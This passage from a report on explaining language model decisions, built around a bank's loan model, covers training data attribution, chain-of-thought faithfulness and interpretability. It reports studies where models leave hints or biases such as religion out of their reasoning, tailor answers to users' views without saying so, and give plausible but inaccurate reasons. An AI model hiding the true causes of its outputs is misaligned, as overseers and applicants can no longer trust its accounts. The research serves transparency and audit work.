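Deleting the example means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the parameters shift by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$. We then multiply this shift by the gradient of the loss on the query $z'$, which is the output whose origin we want to trace:

$$I(z, z') = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

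The result estimates how much the query's loss would rise without the example. A positive score means that the example made the output more probable. Researchers often drop the $1/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking.

We can check the estimate on a model with one parameter. Suppose we fit a constant $\theta$ to the targets 1, 2, 3 and 6, using the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The best fit is their mean, 3. The gradient for the target 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$ and each example has curvature 1, so the formula predicts that deleting the 6 will shift the fit by $-3/4 = -0.75$. The actual shift is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The formula underestimates the shift because it uses the curvature of all four examples, and deleting one removes a quarter of that curvature.

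Take a query with a target of 2. Its loss at the original fit is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the estimated change in loss is $1 \times (-0.75) = -0.75$. The true change is −0.5, because the new fit of 2 brings the loss down to zero. This time the estimate is too large, since it follows a straight line down while the real loss levels off. The same calculation for each of the four examples gives:

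| Deleted example | New fit | True change in the query's loss | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | +0.89 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.75 |

Most of the numbers are wrong, but the order is right. The 1 does the most to support a prediction of 2, because the fit of 3 was too high for this query and the 1 pulled it down more than the 2 did. Someone looking for the training example most similar to the query would have picked the 2. An influential example need not resemble the output, so it is hard to judge these methods by reading the examples they return.

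The shortfall in the predicted shift shrinks as the data grows, but the derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and the standard fixes move the formula away from the leave-one-out effect. Leave-one-out itself also handles duplicates poorly, as it did with the credit report and the bank statement. If the model learns the same thing from forty files, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing.

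### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10,000 trillion entries. This matrix is too large to store, let alone invert, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler. Most of these methods also compress each example's gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.

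Gradient similarity, or GradSim, scores a training example by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. A high score means that training on the example would push the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the output itself. The method does not account for curvature.

Some directions appear in the gradients of many texts and would otherwise dominate every score. TrackStar roughly corrects for this by estimating those directions from the compressed gradients and giving them less weight.

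K-FAC approximates the curvature more closely. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the signals entering a layer are statistically independent of the error signals that training sends back through it. Two small matrices can then replace one enormous one. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the two matrices hold about 1.2 million numbers in total, instead of 348 billion. EK-FAC corrects part of the approximation error with another pass over the training data. In a small check by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC and EK-FAC produced almost the same rankings, so the team used K-FAC, which requires less computation.

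Other methods follow the training run instead of examining only the finished model, and so don't need to assume that training reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse a formula of this kind. For an example used at step $t^*$ of $T$ steps, with learning rates $\eta_t$, it is

$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(\theta_T, z')^\top \left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(\theta_{t^*}, z)$$

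The gradient on the right represents the example's effect on the parameters when the model trained on it. The product in the middle tracks how later training steps changed that effect, and the gradient on the left converts what remains into a change in the query's loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step removes a tenth of the remaining effect, so about 12% is left after twenty steps. SOURCE approximates this kind of calculation, and MAGIC is designed to compute it almost exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their study because the methods are hard to scale to many queries.

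The accuracy of these predictions depends a good deal on the update rule and learning rate used in training. Deng and colleagues point out that earlier formulas assumed a simple update rule, although developers almost always train current models with the more complicated AdamW. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas' predictions with the results of actual retraining. On GPT-2, at the lowest of three learning rates, the rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.48 with the earlier formula and 0.84 with the AdamW version. On Llama 3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, the AdamW version reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest.

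In *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for these methods, the AdamW version reached a correlation of 0.845 on GPT-2 and MAGIC reached 0.833. These correlations are high, but the training data consisted of 512 short passages. The researchers also measured the speed and memory use of several simpler methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but they tested accuracy only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

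Both teams obtained the true effects by replaying the same training run with one example missing. Because this removes chance, the bank can learn what this particular model would have done without a file. But an engineer planning a repair needs to know what a fresh round of training would produce, and the replay doesn't show that.

### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models, searches the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word and displays the documents that contain them. It doesn't use gradients, and anyone can check a match by reading it.

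A match between an output and a training document does not show that the document caused the output, and OLMoTrace does not claim that it does. If the model's assessment contains the phrase "irregular income", thousands of training documents may contain it too, and the model would probably have written the same words without any one of them. The training files that led the model to count a postcode against an applicant may share no distinctive phrase with the refusal.

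Keyword search is a looser kind of matching. The usual formula, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found that BM25 often matched examples on stock instruction phrases that many training examples share. A bank's credit files, which all follow the same form, would probably cause the same problem.

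### Looking for the source of a fact

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two main ways to test an attribution method. One is to check whether the method's scores predict the outputs of retrained models. The other is to take an output with a known source and check whether the method ranks that source near the top. The second test takes much less compute, and early results from it were discouraging.

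Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Grosse's team read the highest-scoring examples and found that many shared surface features with the query but not its meaning, although larger models gave more abstract matches. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a factual answer were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In a 2025 study by Chang and others, TrackStar did worse than BM25 at finding documents that state a given fact.

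Keyword search is designed to find statements of a fact, whereas a causal method might properly rank something else higher, as the toy example shows. A fairer comparison would measure effects on the model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did this with small models in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a model for one further step on the ten passages that each method ranked highest, then measured how far the probability of the original output changed in either direction. For sentences about Wikipedia topics, BM25's passages changed it by 57%, TrackStar's by 8.9% and random passages by 8.8%. TrackStar therefore did no better than chance, though the researchers had left out the part of it that adapts to the query.

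The researchers' own method briefly trains one version of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for the training passages whose losses differ most between the two. The ten passages it chose changed the output's probability by 78%. In a test covering only four outputs, the researchers also deleted each method's top passages and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting the passages chosen by their own method did the most damage.

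### A test with the source removed

No earlier study of pretraining data had confirmed that the model learned the behaviour in question from the documents the researchers expected to find. Sindlinger and colleagues confirmed this by training two models, one on a full text collection and one on the same collection without any sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for those questions, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

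The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They took four grammatical patterns from pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The facts were relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To isolate the difference that made a sentence correct, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one.

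Removing the sentences worked well for most of the grammar. On words like "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"), accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Facts were harder to remove. With Wikipedia as the training text, accuracy on facts that the text supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, partly because the filtered model got some questions right that the full model got wrong. Only the full model got 261 of the facts right.

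The researchers then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern or fact:

| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words like "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

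K-FAC performed best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar performed best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 found sentences with "himself" and "herself" every time by matching the word, but in most other cases it did worse than the best attribution method.

Many of the remaining examples were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. A model may well learn to answer "Paris" partly from seeing the word often, so the sentences with only one name aren't necessarily mistakes.

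Other high-scoring examples were probably errors. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length. The scaling stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating, but it gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text. In the toy case, it would give the targets 1 and 2 equal scores, because only the direction of each gradient would remain.

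This is the most careful test so far of whether influence functions find the training examples they should, and its result is moderately encouraging. An engineer who reads the top ten sentences will usually see something relevant to the model's behaviour, but can't assume that any one of them taught the model that behaviour. The results would probably be worse in practice, because subtracting the influence on a wrong answer requires knowing the right one. Without that step, the rankings for "himself" and for words like "anymore" no longer reliably found the pattern. The models were also small, and the researchers trained each only once.

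### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

A compliance officer who has found the suspect files will want to know whether removing them solves the problem. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), using four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions, changed the top or bottom 2.5% in various ways, and retrained the models.

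Deleting the examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. The model declined to respond more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they were definite responses. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect, so the scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

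On one safety test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the unmodified OLMo2-7B model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught it to refuse lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the influential examples so that they complied with harmful requests cut the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten. The influence scores therefore showed where changing the training data would have the most effect, but not that the original examples had caused the model to refuse.

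In their July 2026 post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee report a similar problem with deleting training data. They removed fine-tuning data that showed a particular trait, such as heavy use of bold type or a tendency to present both sides of an issue, and retrained OLMo. Most of the traits barely changed.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) had much more success in *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned two models on data that included bad medical advice or insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Their method replaces the single output in the influence formula with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the unwanted trait. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every case. A simplified version of the method took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples,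 compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions.

The difference probably comes from the data. Half of each dataset in these experiments was deliberately bad, so the trait had an obvious source that the researchers could remove. In ordinary training data, a habit may come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little, or from pretraining, which filtering the fine-tuning data can't undo. The loan officer's 400 files are only 2% of the bank's collection, and the model may have picked up the same prejudice from the internet before it saw any of them, so deleting them will probably help less than the bank hopes. Correcting the decisions in those files and retraining seems more promising, though nobody has tested this on credit decisions, and it can change the model's behavior more than intended. When Luo and colleagues rewrote answers to make a model safer, the model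 also refused more harmless requests.

### Different methods blame different examples

Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve attribution methods on seven models and five sets of fine-tuning data. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Methods from different families ranked the same training documents very differently, and the correlation between rankings based on gradients and those based on similarity in meaning was negligible.

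An easier test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method was based on shared words and the other on similar meaning.

Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, and each may capture a different kind of influence. But a gradient method could give the compliance officer quite a different list of suspect files than a text search would. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

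### Who can use training data attribution

Influence functions require a model's weights and training data, and a customer of a closed model has neither. If the bank used a downloadable model whose training data is private, it could score its own 20,000 files but not the pretraining data. Outsiders can do the full analysis only on models such as OLMo, whose developers publish both the weights and the training data.

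A bank that already suspects specific files may not need attribution scores. If the provider offers fine-tuning, the bank can fine-tune the model with and without the loan officer's 400 files, several times each to allow for chance, and compare refusal rates for the relevant postcodes. This measures the effect of the whole group directly and avoids the problem of duplicates. Attribution scores are more useful when nobody knows which files to suspect. An engineer can use them to choose a few hundred files to read, then retrain the model to test any suspicion that the reading raises.

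In a copyright dispute, an author may want to prove that a developer trained a model on her book. Influence functions can't help, because they only score documents that the analyst already has. Once a court or the developer gives her access to the training data, a search for matching text can show that the book is there and that the model reproduced a passage from it. Neither result shows that the model's output would have been different without her copy, especially if websites quote the same passage.

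Paying authors according to their influence would be harder still. If two newspapers print the same agency report, leave-one-out could give each almost no credit. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in the scores could lead to unfair payments and undeserved blame. Anyone dividing money this way should agree on the method before computing scores, and check a sample of the scores by retraining.

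## Can a model's own reasons and citations be trusted?

The quickest way to get an explanation of why a model recommended refusal is to ask it. A language model will nearly always give fluent reasons, and the bank doesn't need its weights, its training data or repeated runs to get them. These self-explanations can be reasons given after the answer, a chain of thought written before it, or citations attached to the model's claims.

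The model generates all three one token at a time, just as it generates the recommendation. Suppose it refused the applicant because of her overdrafts and her postcode. A self-explanation that mentions both is accurate, one that mentions only the overdrafts is incomplete, and one that cites a recent change of job that made no difference is invented. These explanations can read equally well, and the model's training doesn't directly reward the accurate one.

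### Reasons given after the answer

When a loan officer asks a model to explain a recommendation it has already made, the model's input contains the file, the recommendation and the question. The model then generates the kind of text that usually follows such a question. Its answer can be accurate because it can still draw on the vectors it computed while producing the recommendation. But anyone who read the file could guess a reason such as "irregular income" without knowing anything about the model, so a reason's being sensible isn't evidence that it's accurate.

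Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test self-explanations by prediction. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly different case. The researchers took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and income. For most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. A second model, the predictor, saw the first case, the original model's answer to it, and the second case. It then predicted the original model's answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

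$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, including those from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, equivalent to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Another model can only give plausible reasons, so self-explanations seem to contain some information about the model that wrote them.

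On the other hand, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Such cases didn't mainly involve sex or race, however. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when education differed between the two cases, and no more common when sex, race or age did.

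Details in a bank's real data also tend to go together. If applicants from one postcode mostly have irregular incomes, the explanation "irregular income" will help an observer predict refusals even when the model is going by the postcode. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses both people and models as observers, treats this kind of prediction test as a measure of how useful an explanation is. It is probably safer to read Mayne and colleagues' results that way too.

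### Reasons written before the answer

A chain of thought is more plausible as the real explanation, because the model computes its answer partly from that text. But the text can still leave out other causes of the answer. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a position paper, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

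To look for omissions in a model's reasoning, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that favours a different option. They keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option. The hint presumably caused the change, so they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased prompts by arranging the answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an expert, and these hints changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), including a professor's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata and an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. Young reports that when a hint changed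 the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking assessment is no more likely to be complete than a short one.

In early 2026, Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using the six kinds of hint and 498 questions on academic subjects. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

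These rates are mostly higher than Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean models have become more open about their reasons. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second. The prompts and model versions differed, and so did the method for deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three such methods to the same 10,276 cases:

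| What counts as acknowledging the hint | All hints | Professor's suggestion | Rank of Qwen3.5-27B among the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match with a list of set phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% | 1st |
| A match, or the majority verdict of three other models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 1st |
| Claude Sonnet 4's verdict on whether the hint served as a reason | 69.7% | 53.9% | 7th |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases Claude Sonnet 4 didn't classify the suggestion as one of their stated reasons for the answer. A model might mention the professor's view in passing in its chain of thought, then justify the same option on other grounds. The bank would have the same problem if an assessment listed the applicant's postcode among her details but discussed only her income.

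Whether a hint is right or wrong also affects how often models acknowledge it. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that every Claude model tested acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, and that twenty other models followed the same pattern. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The hints in Young's comparison of methods all pointed to wrong answers, so his rates may be too high for an influence that agrees with the rest of the evidence, such as a postcode that points to refusal in an already weak file.

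### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that influenced models' loan decisions, among other tasks, without the models mentioning them. They asked seven models to approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another model read a few applications and suggested factors that might affect the outcome. For each factor, software then made two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. If a factor has no effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. The researchers reported a factor as a hidden bias if the imbalance was statistically significant and the model had cited the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

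One factor was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Either assessment would look acceptable to a loan officer who saw only one.

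The pair is a good illustration, but it doesn't prove that religion decided that case. The model assessed each version once, and a slight change in wording can be enough to change a borderline decision. In those cases religion had no influence for the model to mention, so the 12.4% figure may make the model seem to omit religion's influence more often than it did. The evidence for the bias is the imbalance across all 2,500 applications. The bias was small, and the researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

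How information reaches the model also affects whether its reasoning mentions it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on matters of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with clues to the user's views. Some clues were plain summaries, and others were raw material such as emails or browsing history. They appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. For answers that matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

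All 15 models recorded it less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, and less often when the clue was in raw material than when it was in a summary. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Some answers would have matched the user's views anyway, which makes the absolute rates hard to interpret but is less of a problem for comparisons that use identical text. A bank's model typically works from raw payslips and statements, often fetched by software, and the tested models disclosed least under those conditions. However, credit risk isn't a matter of opinion in the same way, and nobody has repeated the test on loan files.

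### When an omission matters

Some researchers think hint experiments make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything a transformer computes, so leaving out a hint doesn't show that the rest of the text is false.

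They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to the original answer. For three small models, this happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. For instance, the professor's suggestion might lead the model to write an argument for option B, which then leads it to answer B.

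This is a fair argument that the chain of thought helps cause the output, but it doesn't help the applicant much. A paragraph about her irregular income may well have contributed to the refusal. But if her postcode led the model to write that paragraph, a steadier income won't get her the loan.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran the models many times on each question and counted how often at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, the figure for one model approached 90% in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the omissions are mostly due to limited space. But a 13% chance of a mention in each run would be enough to produce that figure, and an applicant receives only one letter. For the other two models, the figure stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

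The argument for chains of thought is stronger for tasks that a model can't do without writing the steps down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers chose maths problems that the models could not solve and supplied clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decipher. The researchers required numerical answers because a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice test. They also wrote prompts that pushed the models to use the clues.

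In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. The researchers found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. However, they used a relaxed standard, under which a chain of thought that correctly works through the clue "7 + 8 × 2" passes even if it claims the numbers came from a dream. Under the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

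METR also had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the answer came from a clue. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged only 3.8% of those that did not. This is very good, but its usefulness depends on how rare the behaviour is. If one answer in a hundred relied on a clue, about four out of five flagged answers would be false positives.

The bank's model may well need to write down intermediate figures to compare the applicant's debts with her income over six months of statements, and these figures would then appear in its chain of thought. But a postcode, a surname or a sentence about religion can affect its output without any written steps. The factors that most worry a compliance officer are therefore among the easiest for a chain of thought to leave out.

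### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Most of these experiments used the full chain of thought, which customers of commercial models often can't see. According to the LessWrong post, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers show only a summary. If the summary doesn't mention the postcode, the bank can't tell whether the postcode was missing from the model's reasoning or only from the summary.

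Some products show only the final answer, which can leave out much more than the chain of thought does. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never contained them in 819 cases, although 93% of its chains of thought did. The count relies on keywords, some of which, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear for other reasons. Even so, a bank that stores only the finished assessment is probably discarding the more informative text.

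A reasoning summary that describes careful checking isn't a sign of a more reliable answer. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked the model for 20 references relevant to each of 1,000 academic papers, at low and high reasoning effort. At high effort, the summaries were longer and more often described checks of authors, titles and other details. But within each setting, references were not consistently more accurate when the summary described more checking. The model had no search tool, so it could not check the references against an outside record.

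Full access to the reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Does the cited source exist?

A reader can look up a model's citations, so they seem easier to trust than its reasons. Each citation still raises three separate questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it.

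A model without a search tool writes references in the same way as any other text, so it can combine a real author with a likely title and a suitable journal. Mobini and colleagues looked up GPT-5.5's references in four bibliographic databases. They counted a reference as verified if it closely matched a record's title, loosely matched its author list, and had the same first author. At low effort, 78.3% of the references passed. At high effort, 84.8% passed, which still leaves about three unverified references in a list of twenty. Some of the unverified references may be real works that the databases don't contain, or close matches with a wrong detail, rather than inventions. Average rates at low effort ranged from 53.3% to 85.6% across fields.

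The obvious way to check a reference is to look it up, which needs no access to the model. Where there is no database to search, the bank could try a method by Agrawal and others that Mobini and colleagues describe. The bank would ask the model several questions about the reference it gave, such as who wrote it, and treat inconsistent answers as a warning. This catches some invented references but not all.

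Retrieval-augmented generation largely avoids the problem because the software supplies the documents. If the bank's model cites "March statement, page 2", a simple program can check whether that page is in the file.

### Does the source support the claim?

A real page can still not support the sentence that cites it. For example, the assessment may mention "repeated overdrafts" and cite a March statement that shows only one. Mobini and colleagues' check would not catch this, because it shows only that a publication exists.

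According to Mobini and colleagues, Wu and others (2025) distinguish between a working web address, a source that supports an individual statement, and sources that support the whole response in medical question answering. The last standard is much harder to meet. If a response makes ten claims and each has a 90% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported only about 35% of the time, assuming errors are independent. This standard matters because a patient may act on the one unsupported claim, such as a claim about a dose.

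A loan officer can check whether a source supports a claim by reading the two together. This takes time but requires no knowledge of how the model works. If the file has only a few documents, the bank has little excuse for not checking every claim that counts against the applicant. The applicant can check these claims too if the letter cites the documents they came from.

### Did the model use the source?

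A citation can pass both tests and still misdescribe where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. In its example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. If the model instead cites a document that contains the word "Berlin" but doesn't say that Berlin is the capital, the citation is both unfaithful and wrong.

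A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer, but the bank does, because it expects the model to follow its documents when they change. Suppose the assessment says the bank limits debt repayments to 40% of income and correctly cites the lending policy. The model may have taken the figure from the policy, or it may have learned from its training data that 40% is a common limit. If the bank lowers the limit to 35%, a model relying on its training data could keep applying 40% while citing the new policy.

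The bank can find out by changing the policy's figure to 35% in a test file and running the model again. If the assessment still gives 40%, the cited policy was not the source of the figure. Deleting the policy, or scoring its sentences with a method such as ContextCite, tests this less directly. Changing the figure also shows whether the model will follow the document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, which is the situation that worries the bank.

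### What the bank can infer from the model's reasons

Suppose the model's assessment recommends refusing the loan and gives two reasons: the applicant spends 48% of her income on debt repayments, and her income is irregular. The bank can check both against her file. If she actually spends 31%, the assessment contains an error that she could reasonably challenge, whether or not it affected the recommendation. If the 48% figure is correct, the bank still doesn't know whether it affected the recommendation.

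The bank can test whether irregular income mattered by again changing the payslips to show steady income and counting refusals. If refusals clearly fall, it can tell the applicant that irregular income contributed to the recommendation, but not that it was the only reason. The bank can use the model's own account to choose what to test first, and Mayne and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to work better than guessing.

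The bank can infer little from what the assessment leaves out. A statement such as "the applicant's postcode was not a factor" doesn't help either, because the model can write it whether or not it is true. A hundred reruns with a different postcode could easily miss an effect as small as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion, so the compliance officer would have to change the postcode in thousands of files and compare the totals.

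If an assessment does give the postcode as a reason, the bank has grounds to investigate before sending the letter, even though a model can name a factor that had no effect on its decision. The bank should therefore keep the fullest reasoning its provider supplies and search it for factors that should play no part in lending.

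## What does looking inside the model explain?

If an applicant's postcode changed the model's recommendation, it did so by changing numbers computed inside the model, whether or not the postcode appears in the chain of thought. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from those numbers how a model got from a prompt to an output. This requires access to the model's weights, so for a closed model only the provider can do it.

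### From activations to features

As a model runs, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at each token position. Each number comes from one neuron, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active for overdrafts, chess openings and Portuguese verbs, so an analyst learns very little from seeing it active. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept across many of them.

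Researchers use dictionary learning to try to undo this mixing. They train a second network to rebuild the activations from a very large collection of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Many of these sparse features respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a medical condition. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

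Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. Besides attention, a transformer layer has a block of neurons that processes each position separately, and the transcoder learns to imitate these blocks. Each feature reads the model's vector at one layer and can write to the block outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, the feature activities $a^\ell$ and the imitated block output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

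$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which keeps most features inactive. Training adjusts the weights $W$ to bring $\hat{y}^\ell$ close to the real output, with a penalty for using many features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest dictionary has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a fair amount of what the blocks compute.

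### From features to a graph

Replacing the original blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which approximates the original using parts that people can label. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in just 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by covering only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

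To explain a particular output, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model for that prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and hold the attention weights at the values the original model computed. These corrections force the replacement model to give the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

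An attribution graph then traces one output token back through the corrected model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Each link shows how much one node directly contributed to another:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

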